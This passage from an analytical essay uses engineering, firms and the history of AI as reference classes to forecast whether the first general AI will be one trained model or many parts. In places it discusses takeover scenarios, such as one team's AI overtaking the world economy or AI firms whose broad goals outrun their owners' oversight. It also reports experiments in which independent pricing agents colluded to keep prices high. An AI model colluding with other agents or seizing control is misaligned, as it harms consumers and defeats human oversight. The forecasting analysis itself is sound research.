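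The kind of production also matters. Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, contrasts platforms, where users combine components as they like, with processes in which every step is essential and the slowest one limits output. Suppose each step can handle either 80 or 100 units a day, with equal probability. One step handles 90 on average, a chain of two handles 85, and a chain of ten handles barely more than 80. Dividing the work more finely therefore reduces output unless someone oversees the whole chain and fixes the bottlenecks. Baldwin argues that this favoured large integrated firms, while platforms reward modularity because every new component gives users more options. In computing, the integrated firms that dominated in 1980 had practically disappeared by 2000.

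### The conditions general AI meets

Nobody in this literature has counted integrated and modular designs across a fair sample of technologies, so engineering provides no single figure to compare with the 2/3 from Laplace's rule. How often each design occurs depends on conditions that differ between parts of an AI system.

The first general AI meets Christensen's condition for integration almost by definition. Until it exists, AI falls short of what people want on at least some of the tasks they routinely do, so developers have good reason to give up flexibility for performance. This applies most directly to the trained model, because its weaknesses limit everything built on it.

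Developers now commonly start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that they can adapt to many tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* largely left these out, as *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* pointed out more than four years later, so readers could expect developers to train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A foundation model is more like Whitney's transmission case, because the same network translates, plans and writes code, and an engineer can't simply replace the translation part with a better one.

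Drexler has since extended the services model to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, where general intelligence is still a property of flexible systems of services. This is consistent with his earlier definition, which identifies a service by its task and not by the network behind it. But if one network can provide hundreds of services, the services model is no longer a reason to expect many separately trained networks.

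Running copies of a model, by contrast, exchange text, and a program can block a faulty message much as a chip corrects a faulty bit. Long projects also give errors many chances to occur, so Hora's method should help wherever someone can check the pieces. People can check the pieces of a mathematical proof and of much software, but those of a business strategy are harder to check because their results may take years to appear.

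Copies of a language model fall short of Whitney's ideal component. A model's output depends on everything in its input, so a misleading note from one agent can change how the next one behaves. Engineers can test each agent alone and still be surprised by what the team does. In this respect the agents look more like the turbine and the propeller, although they affect each other through information rather than power. This limits how far one can trust the comparison with chips.

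In the sample forecast about 100 month-long projects, the engineering record supports predicting that a single trained model will produce most of the output. It also supports predicting that many copies will work at the same time, at least on projects with pieces that can be checked. The evidence on control is mixed, because System/360 started under one company and ended up surrounded by independent suppliers. Watches and jet engines have no goals, so the record provides almost no evidence about goals.

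These answers apply to the first system to pass the test. If Christensen was right, developers will have less reason to rely on one model once general AI does more than most users need, and cheaper specialised models could do much of the work. Later systems might then contain more kinds of model than the first.

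## Firms and economies as the reference class

Companies, unlike watches and jet engines, have goals. They also do things that no single person can, such as running a railway. They are therefore perhaps the closest precedent for an AI system more capable than any individual. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of how AI might move from human-level generality to abilities far beyond it, compares such a system to research institutions, which solve problems that even the most widely read scholar could not. It suggests that AI agents could likewise combine into "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose goals might differ from those of their members.

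This class gives mixed evidence, though, because managers can decide for everyone inside a firm, while prices coordinate thousands of firms in a market with nobody in charge. A forecast from this class therefore depends on how much of an economy tends to end up inside one firm and what stops that firm from growing further.

### How lumpy industries and innovations are

Marx and Engels predicted that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giants. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson compares this with the fear that a few powerful AI agents will take over the world. He also mentions the similar belief that wars between states will naturally end with one empire ruling everyone.

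Hanson was responding to Drexler's report and to its critics, including Ngo. He reads the critics as expecting AI services to be "lumpy", meaning that one big system will do a wide range of tasks so much more efficiently than several small ones that nobody will want to split it up. Economists have long studied the same issue in companies as "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself when it has to fit closely with the firm's central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Without such reasons, Hanson says, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge.

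Innovation can be lumpy too, even if tasks divide neatly, because one developer might find a single improvement large enough to leave everyone else behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of the extreme case, where a small team keeps a new AI design secret and its system overtakes the rest of the world economy within days to months. Hanson considers this unlikely, partly because the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he also cites locomotives. The performance of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain.

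Hanson thought in that interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and progress since then has been much faster than this would suggest. But fast progress can still consist of many small steps. The bigger difficulty is that thousands of minor improvements can all go into one model, just as they went into one locomotive, so small steps don't imply small systems. Hanson's evidence on innovation therefore counts against one team suddenly pulling far ahead, but it doesn't show how many parts the leading systems will have.

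Marx's claim about firm size needs more qualification than he gives it. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics to trace the size of American businesses from 1918 to 2018. Since the early 1930s, the share of corporate assets held by the top 1 per cent of corporations has risen from 70 to 97 per cent, and the share held by the top 0.1 per cent from 47 to 88 per cent. Production did become more concentrated, as Marx expected, but not in a handful of firms, since the top 0.1 per cent still comprises thousands of companies. They also point out that concentration can fall in a particular product market while it rises across the economy, because large firms expand into each other's markets.

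This record is better evidence for several large AI companies than for a single one or many small suppliers. But it comes from one country, and antitrust laws helped shape it.

### A pizza company that outgrows its recipe

Figures on concentration show who controls production, but not what the producers are trying to achieve. Peter McCluskey, an investor who has written about Drexler's work, explored producers' goals in 2022 with an imaginary company called Peter's Paleo Pizza. He counts a system as more of an agent when its goals cover more areas of life and reach further into the future. In his thought experiment, the company starts without any dangerously broad goals, and the question is how long it stays that way.

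At first McCluskey is the sole owner and makes every strategic decision, and the cooks follow the recipe exactly. McCluskey thinks this arrangement could work with up to a few hundred employees, although by then supervision would take up most of the owner's attention. The company still resembles one of Drexler's services, because it produces a specified result by a specified method.

Once the company has thousands of employees, its owner can no longer specify everything. McCluskey doesn't want to write detailed instructions about whom to hire or how staff should learn their skills, but wants employees to understand how to balance aims such as tasty food and healthy food. The company then begins to act like an agent, because its employees choose the means and weigh the aims against each other. McCluskey calls it at least weakly agent-like and thinks it stretches the definition of a service.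 The one remaining safeguard is a strict limit on spending for long-term development if that spending threatens to exceed a few per cent of the company's resources.

To expand further, McCluskey stops managing and invests in many companies. Investors tend to reward companies for maximising the value of their future profits, and McCluskey wouldn't try very hard to predict how much each one will spend on research. Development is no longer limited, and the goal covers anything that might be profitable. McCluskey says this clearly breaks the constraints that Drexler wants for safe AI services.

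The portfolio has the most distributed structure of the three arrangements and the broadest goal. Its companies are separate and have separate managers, and nobody in it gives orders to everyone else. An AI system could develop the same way, so having many parts, or even many owners, would be poor evidence that its goals are bounded.

A thought experiment can show that this is possible but not how often it happens. McCluskey also finds it unclear whether investors would behave differently if corporations were new, changed unusually fast and carried risks that were hard to judge. Even so, the pressure in the example is realistic, because supervision takes attention at every stage and the owner can supervise less by stating a broader goal.

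### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues borrow more from markets than from firms. The members of a "patchwork AGI" become general as a group because their skills complement each other. In their example, agent A has to produce a report on a company's finances, which no member of the group could do alone. Agent A asks agent B to find news and official filings, agent C to extract the figures and agent D to run code that analyses the trends, and then writes the summary itself.

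A market could extend this to general ability without anyone planning it. An agent that can't do a task finds another with the right skill or tool, and delegates the work or pays for it. If no agent can do the whole task, the agents divide it. Demand for particular skills encourages developers to supply specialised agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents connect to tools and to each other, make these exchanges easier. General ability might then build up slowly as skills accumulate, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

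Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it also hired human experts for narrow jobs but set the objectives itself. To identify patchwork AGI, they would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

The main reason given for expecting a patchwork of agents is cost. The most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. A model may also reason at doctoral level on one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Combining agents with different weaknesses could compensate for such mistakes.

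The cost argument is better evidence about how people will use AI than about which system will first be general. Cheap models can take over the easy tasks, but a system becomes general by managing the hardest ones. The argument still matters for the earlier question of whether a single model will produce 90 per cent of the first general system's output, because sending routine work to cheaper models would reduce the main model's share.

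The argument from uneven abilities has weakened. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026, models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A model with fewer gaps in its abilities gains less from working with partners. The financial report example also involves less specialisation than it seems to, because one model with access to search, a document reader and a code interpreter could fill all four roles.

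How much a group gains from filling gaps depends on how different its members are. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of firms staffed by people and AI, illustrate this with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. They rate a team by the harmonic mean of its average scores, which penalises weakness in either skill:

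2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 for coders alone, and 2/(1/5 + 1/5) = 5 for equal numbers of each.

Adding more coders would leave the first figure at 1.8. Copies of one model are like a team of coders in this respect, because they all have the same weaknesses. A patchwork therefore needs different models, or at least agents with different tools and information.

### When the workers are copies

The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because dealing with outsiders is costly. As Dwarkesh Patel puts it in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a company doesn't have to rehire its staff and rent a new office every morning. Firms grow when coordinating work inside them gets cheaper and, by the same reasoning, should shrink when buying from others gets cheaper.

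Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human firms eventually lose efficiency as they grow. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so some of it disappears whenever one person hands work to another. They also have careers of their own to think about. In the model's worked example, a firm has *m* workers with competence *L* and coordination ability *c*, and output per worker is

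*L* × exp(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)ᶜ⁻¹.

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net cost of coordination, which keeps rising with size if *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

*m* = *φ*/(1 − *c*) − 1.

The example sets *φ* at 1.75. The best size is then 6 workers if *c* is 0.75, 174 if it is 0.99 and 1,749 if it is 0.999. Once *c* reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Competence does not appear in the formula for the best size, so more competent workers make a firm more productive without changing its best size.

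Copies of one AI model might reach that threshold. They can share an objective and hand over a complete record of their work, so all three human limits may be weaker for them. In the economic model, almost all production moves into one giant AI firm if the AI's coordination ability exceeds 1 and demand is large enough.

Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc", expect regulation and competition between AI providers to prevent anything so extreme, and cite early tests in which teams of agents coordinated badly. Their model also includes only one type of AI, which any firm can rent at the same price. It can therefore inform forecasts of how many AIs will work together under one owner, but not forecasts of whether those AIs will all be copies of the same AI model, because it assumes they will be.

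Patel imagines copies of a single AI chief executive replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, with the original absorbing what each copy learns. Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay also covers only one side of Coase's comparison, the cost of organising work inside the firm. The shared standards that Tomašev and colleagues describe would make it cheaper to deal with outsiders, so firms would grow only if internal costs fell faster.

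Cheaper communication did not simply centralise firms in the past. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, who found that information technology led firms to decentralise, and a model by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg in which cheaper communication produces flatter organisations. These precedents apply only partly to general AI, because better telephones and computers never let firms copy an experienced employee.

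Copying weakens the case for specialists most of all. People specialise largely because learning a profession takes years, but a copy of an AI starts work already trained. According to *From AGI to ASI*, groups of AI agents today often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and nobody yet knows how much identical copies can gain from teamwork. Patel still expects specialised copies, because complex skills may take a lot of resources to keep in every model, even though facts take little. Overall, the division of labour in human firms is still weak evidence that general AI will need many different models.

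McCluskey's point about delegation holds up better. An AI manager with thousands of copies might supervise every detail and not need to give its workers broad aims. But the firm's human owners would have no more attention than they do now. Patel expects the gap between an AI firm and its shareholders to widen, since the workers would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing. The owners would then be tempted to set a broad goal such as profit, whether the firm ran one model or fifty.

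Firms made up of AI copies would still need to be tested by the market. Patel argues that internal planning can beat market competition in the short run, but that a firm that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want unless profits and losses correct it. Copies probably need this correction more than people do, because they may all make the same mistake.

However, separate ownership doesn't guarantee that AI systems will check each other. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) review experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and note similar evidence from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software in 2017. A market of AI agents could have many owners and still behave, in some respects, like a single firm.

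The record of firms is most useful for forecasting whether one organisation could stop every part of the first general AI. A hundred people could finish the sample forecast's 100 month-long projects in a month, and many firms employ that many people. So even if AI copies coordinated no better than people, the limits on firm size would not prevent one company from running the whole system. The likelier obstacle is that the company may buy some parts of the system instead of making them. If it rents another firm's model for tasks that are easy to specify in a contract, it can stop sending work to that model but can't switch it off.

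## The history of AI as the reference class

Earlier AI systems are better evidence than firms of whether developers will build general AI as one trained model or several, because AI developers have faced this choice many times. They could build parts separately and join them, or train one system on the whole task, which is called end-to-end learning. Earlier AI systems are also the narrowest reference class with several members.

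### Speech recognition

The change from joined parts to a single network is especially well documented in speech recognition. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes a classical recogniser with four main components. The first turns sound into numerical features, an acoustic model matches these to speech sounds, a language model estimates which sequences of words are likely, and a search procedure picks the best sentence. Such systems also needed a hand-curated pronunciation dictionary. As *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) points out, engineers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately. Each model could therefore improve at its own task without making the final transcript more accurate.

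An end-to-end recogniser replaces these models with one network, trained as a whole to reduce errors in the transcript. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) compared a network of this kind with Google's joined system at the time. The network got 5.6 per cent of words wrong on voice searches, against 6.7 per cent for the joined system, and took up 0.4 gigabytes instead of 7.2. However, it still used an old part, a separate 80-gigabyte model with which both systems rescored their candidate sentences.

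By 2026 some separate parts had returned to speech recognition. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a speech language model was the most accurate system on a public leaderboard in September. Such models are often made by training a small network to connect a sound encoder and a large language model that have each already been trained. IBM's best single network was only 0.7 per cent behind the leader in accuracy, whereas a year earlier *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) had ranked the best network of the same type 34th. But IBM's network had learned partly by imitating a language model, using an extra component that IBM removed after training.

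The parts probably came back because of the available data. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that joint training requires a single kind of data, here transcribed speech, and that text without audio is much more plentiful. Adding a language model lets developers use that text too.

### The other fields

The leading translation systems of the early 2010s combined a table of translated phrases, a model of word order and a model of the target language. Google began switching to a single neural network in 2016. The best translators are now general-purpose language models. *Best LLM for Translation in 2026*, a ranking by the translation company Alconost based on its own data, has such models in the top three places and dedicated engines such as DeepL in the bottom half. In an annual contest with 60 systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the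 top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, according to Lingohub, a company that sells translation software.

Translation, Drexler's standard example of an AI service, no longer needs its own model. Ngo expected this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, arguing that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need similar abilities, putting those abilities in one system is probably more efficient.

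Some translation systems still divide the work when they run. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write and refine several candidate translations, then compare them in pairs and vote for a winner. Whether dividing the work this way helps is a separate question from how developers train the models.

Board-game programs have kept a part that people write. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a very fast search with rules that experts had helped to write for judging positions. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts that it then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. The version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had separate networks for suggesting moves and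 judging positions. Its 2017 successor used one network for both, but still used a search procedure that people had designed. The leading chess program, Stockfish, also pairs a hand-written search with a small trained network.

Protein structure prediction followed a similar course. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaFold used a network to estimate distances within the protein, and a separate procedure then found a shape to fit them. The 2020 version used one network trained to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and for many proteins its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. It still relied on a separate database search for related proteins.

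The table covers these four fields and five others. The last column gives the number of trained models in a typical leading system, not counting fixed programs such as compilers.

| Field | System of joined parts | What replaced it | Leading design by 2026 | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Acoustic model, dictionary, language model, search | Single networks, from about 2017 | Sound encoder joined to a language model | Several |
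| Translation | Phrase table, word-order model, language model | Single networks, from 2016 | General language model | One |
| Labelling images | Hand-designed feature detectors and a classifier | Deep networks, from 2012 | Single network | One |
| Board games | Search and hand-written rules for judging positions | Self-taught network, from 2017 | Network and hand-written search | One |
| Protein structure | Distance predictor and folding procedure | Single network, 2020 | Network and database search | One |
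| Driving | Separate modules for perception, prediction and planning | Partly end-to-end networks, from about 2024 | Varies between companies | Varies |
| Writing code | Search through hand-written operations | Language models, from about 2021 | General language model with a compiler and tests | Usually one |
| Mathematics | Hand-written proof search | Language models, from about 2024 | General language model with a proof checker | Usually one |
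| Recommending films | Blends and many specialised models | Language-model rankers, now arriving | Many models | Many |

Driving is the hardest case to classify. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of its hand-written planning code with a network trained end to end. Waymo has also moved towards a shared model, but it keeps an explicit description of the objects around the car and a separate check on the planned route. Developers have good reason to keep such parts, because dangerous situations are rare in the training data and a check that engineers can inspect may catch the network's mistakes in those situations.

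Leaving out recommendation for now, the leading design in six of the eight fields has one trained model. By Laplace's rule, the probability that the next case will have one is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70 per cent. The probability falls to 30 per cent if the model must also work without help from fixed programs, as it does only in translation and image labelling. The higher figure is the relevant one because the sample forecast in the opening section is about whether a single trained model will produce 90 per cent of the output, and a fixed program can help without producing any. A proof checker, for example, approves or rejects a proof without writing any of it.

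### The Netflix Prize

Recommendation is the best-known case in which combining many algorithms won. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program did. A year later, a team called Korbell won an interim prize with a blend of 107 algorithms that improved accuracy by 8.43 per cent. The main prize went in 2009 to a different combination, of hundreds of algorithms, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009), though Korbell's blend is sometimes credited with that win too.

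Most of the 107 results in the blend added very little. According to the team's report, quoted in *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), a blend of three results reduced the error to 0.8793 stars, about 7.6 per cent below the 0.9514 of Netflix's program. A blend of eleven gave an improvement of 8 per cent. In a blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, Netflix said it had put two of the 107 into use. It never used the winning blend of 2009, because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work. Counting contest winners can therefore overstate how common combinations are in products.

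A blend like this is also a poor model for Drexler's services, because the task isn't divided among its algorithms. Each one predicts the same ratings, and combining them helps because they make different mistakes.

The recommenders that companies ran were closer to Drexler's picture. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Netflix said in a 2025 talk that it had built separate models to rank videos, rank rows of videos and find shows a member hadn't watched. Sanjabi and Firooz (2025) write in *360Brew* that ranking and recommendation systems often include thousands of predictive models, which take a lot of labour to maintain. Their team at LinkedIn proposed a single foundation model instead. In August, *GenRec* (2026) reported that a Netflix ranker built on a language model had beaten the existing one, which used thousands of hand-engineered features, in a large test on members.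 That test covered only the ranker, so Netflix may still need other models. But recommenders, though an exception so far, now seem to be moving towards fewer models too.

### The Bitter Lesson

Ngo wrote in January 2019 that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches, because people don't understand the best cognitive structures well enough to design them. Two months later, in *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) drew a broader conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of cheap computing overtakes those systems. He singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing grows.

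Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did far more computation. Those methods became the basis of the classical four-part recogniser, which end-to-end networks later replaced, so speech recognition has twice moved from a method with more built-in human knowledge to one that relies more on computation.

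The Bitter Lesson is mainly about where a system's structure comes from, though people often read it as a prediction that general AI will be one big network. Sutton counts Deep Blue as a success because of its massive search, even though it combined that search with rules written with experts' help. A thousand copies of a model searching for a proof would fit the lesson too. The lesson is therefore a reason to doubt that people will specify each component's job in detail, as Drexler's services require. It is much weaker evidence against a distributed system that works out its own division of labour.

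The main objection came a week later from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues in *A Better Lesson* that human design had moved elsewhere, not disappeared. The best image-labelling networks of the time were built to assume that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks says that learning this from examples would have multiplied the cost of training many times over. People also designed the networks, set up the training and labelled the data, and Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave that work out.

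The image example is weaker now, because later networks without that assumption did just as well when they had enough training images. The general point has held up better. AlphaFold's designers, for instance, built a good deal of geometry into the 2020 network. But the point has only a limited effect on a forecast of architecture, because people can put a lot of ingenuity into a design and still produce a single network.

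*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more important problem for using the history of AI as the reference class. It accepts that domain knowledge becomes less useful as computing grows, but argues that focusing on one domain remains useful. For example, researchers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

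Specialised networks lead in chess and protein structure, while general models lead in translation, code and mathematics. This may be because a translator of contracts benefits from knowing some law, while a chess program does not. Most month-long professional projects are more like translating contracts, which favours a general model for the sample forecast.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models have internal divisions but are still trained as one system. In an ordinary language model, each token passes through the same large block of calculations in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several smaller ones, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. If it chooses two, the layer's output is

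*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*),

where *x* is the list of numbers representing the token, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the chosen experts, and the weights *g*₁ and *g*₂ add up to 1. Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It picks the first two and, with the usual formula, weights the first by e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the second by 0.27. The other two experts do no work on that token, which saves computing. Mixtral, a model that the French company Mistral released in 2023, has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token.

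The word "expert" is misleading, because engineers decide how many experts there will be but don't assign them subjects. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to predict text better, usually with an extra incentive to spread the tokens evenly across the experts. When Mistral's researchers checked which experts handled biology and philosophy papers, they found almost the same pattern for both.

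The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are not AI services, because they have no known task and are useless outside their model. They are more like the modules that emerged in Clune's simulated networks, where a penalty on connections favored division. Engineers divide a mixture-of-experts network to reduce computing costs. The sample forecast would count the whole network as one trained model.

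### How much the record is worth

The eight fields are far from independent, so their advantage as evidence over Ngo's single case of human intelligence is smaller than it sounds. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that one of the main designs for end-to-end speech recognition first became popular in translation. DeepMind built both AlphaGo and AlphaFold. All eight fields also benefited from cheaper computing, and Hanson, in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, says hardware progress seems to drive progress in algorithms. By 2026 the same few general models were leading in translation, code and mathematics, so those three rows of the table are almost one case.

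Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. Nobody has measured *r* for these fields, but if it is 0.5, the eight are worth about 1.8 cases. Keeping the same proportion of successes, Laplace's rule then gives 62 per cent instead of 70. That is slightly less than the 2/3 Ngo gets from one case.

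The choice of fields is also a problem. Sutton chose prominent examples, and several fields in the table are famous because end-to-end learning succeeded in them. The table includes recommendation for the opposite reason, which lowers the uncorrected figure from 70 to 64 per cent. Adding tables of business data would probably lower it further, since combinations of many small decision trees remained hard to beat there long after neural networks became dominant in vision. A fairer test would list every task that had a regular AI contest in, say, 2010 and record how the best system for each works now.

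It is also unclear how far success on narrow tasks carries over to general ones. Most of the eight tasks have plenty of examples and a quick way to score the result, which suits end-to-end training. A month-long project has neither, so developers might have to build a system for it from parts they can train separately, as they now do in speech recognition. But long projects may be harder to divide. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and repeatedly revise it. Ngo could not see how separate services would share such a task.

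The order of events also matters, because the sample forecast is about the first system to succeed. Deep Blue and the 2016 AlphaGo both had joined parts. In mathematics, DeepMind combined two specialised systems to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and general language models reached gold a year later. A single trained network was first to reach only one of these four well-known milestones, AlphaFold's in 2020, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/3 for one success in four. If the mathematics milestone is gold instead of silver, the probability rises to 1/2. Both figures are below the 70 per cent that comes from counting today's leading systems. Christensen expected integrated designs to come first and modular ones later, but in these fields the order was often the reverse. A system of joined parts could be the first to finish the 100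 projects even if a single model can do the same a year later.

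## Whether to use reference classes at all

Depending on which cases they count, forecasters can use the history of AI to get a probability from 1/3 to 70 per cent that one trained model will produce most of the first general AI's output. They can use evolution to get either 1/3 or 2/3 for a unified agent. A forecaster who already prefers one answer can nearly always find a class that supports it. Yudkowsky concluded from similar disputes that people should stop citing competing precedents for AI and argue about how it would work.

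### Reference class tennis

In 2012, while arguing with Karnofsky about tool AI, Yudkowsky complained that he was tired of hearing that X is like Y and Y does Z, so X will do Z too. He wrote that the number of analogies is unlimited and everyone has a different favourite. His examples, which Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), include Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts technology. Kurzweil compared AI with things that improve at a steady exponential rate, as computer chips do under Moore's Law. Hanson compared it with the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky called answering one analogy with another "reference class tennis".

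Yudkowsky found it easier to argue with Nick Bostrom, although they disagreed about how safe it would be to build an AI that only answers questions. They would describe a particular design and try to work out what it would do. One reader objected at the time that this approach also chooses a reference class, because it puts AI among the things that people understand best from their details. That is fair, but Yudkowsky thinks that when people propose different causes, he can ask how simple each proposal is and check it against the evidence, whereas he doesn't know what to do when they propose different classes.

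Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to show what the alternative would look like. He asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, and the precedents conflict. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in strength. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and, by his reckoning, get more than four times as much out of it. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew even faster.

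He argues that each of these processes behaved fairly regularly because of its own mechanics, and that all the observations are true together. A good causal model should therefore reproduce every one of them when given the right conditions, and only then produce a forecast for AI. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat the processes as random draws and ask which kind of curve comes up most often. He adds that strong evidence rarely supports both sides of the same question, so two precedents that seem to conflict strongly are probably about different things. This fits the dispute over architecture quite well, since evolution is mostly evidence about agents and goals, while the record of AI is mostly evidence about how many models developers train.

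A causal model of architecture would have to explain why an octopus has a central brain but leaves the details of movement to its arms. It would also have to explain ant colonies, one-piece transmission cases, the modules of System/360, general-purpose translators, and speech recognisers whose parts merged and then partly separated again. In a rough version of such a model, parts merge when they have to fit each other closely or need the same skills. They separate when connections between them take a lot of resources, when someone can test each part alone, or when the available training data comes in different kinds. This fits all six cases, but it uses five conditions, and anyone could add a sixth for the next case that didn't fit. Yudkowsky concedes the general point that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

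### Moore's Law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky's deeper reason for distrusting precedents comes from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve, so governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern came from a period when the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas argued in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that predicting the effects of a new policy requires a model of the things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

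Moore's Law is a similar pattern. In Yudkowsky's version, computing speed doubles every 18 months. He once asked Kurzweil why a chart of future computing continued the same trend past the point where a cheap computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought the trend should speed up, because engineers produce it and would by then be much faster.

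Suppose the engineers are themselves programs, and they move to the new computers after each doubling. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

after which computing speed is infinite. If they upgrade continuously instead, speed *s* grows according to

d*s*/d*t* = *ks*², with *k* = (ln 2)/18 per month.

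One factor of *s* comes from ordinary exponential growth and the other from the engineers' extra speed. Starting from *s* = 1, the solution is *s* = 1/(1 − *kt*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*k*, or about 26 months.

Neither date is believable, because physical limits would intervene and building a chip factory takes time however fast the engineers think. Yudkowsky defends only the claim that faster engineers should beat the old trend. The trend would stay on schedule only if chips became harder to design at exactly the rate that the engineers improved, which would be an odd coincidence. In his extreme case, minds running a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

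Yudkowsky offers a reasonable reply on the other side's behalf. Anyone can count transistors, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip design or the "knowledge" of engineers. Another theorist could invent different hidden quantities and get a different answer.

The Lucas critique applies to architecture too, because every base rate in the record of AI comes from the work of human engineers. Sanjabi and Firooz wanted a single recommendation model partly to save labour on maintenance, and that reason would weaken if AI systems did the maintenance. But AI systems doing the engineering might also find ways to train one model on kinds of data that people now handle with separate parts. The critique therefore lowers confidence in the base rate, but we can't tell whether the true figure is higher or lower, as we could with the Moore's Law trend.

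### Hanson's weak prior

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world, perhaps within a weekend. Since that would be a sudden, lasting increase in the growth of the world's abilities, Hanson compared it with the last three such increases, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He claims only that they supply a "useful if weak" prior: such events are very rare, each has spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seem to be due mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. He doesn't think any law forces the next increase to resemble them, and he replied in 2013 that he had never claimed to have the one true analogy.

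He argues from frequency that one more new factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign its own mind, is unlikely to cause a jump in growth. Over the last few million years, he says, many dozens of factors in growth have come and gone, but growth has jumped only three times. If "many dozens" means 60, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(60 + 2), or about 6 per cent, that the next factor will cause a jump.

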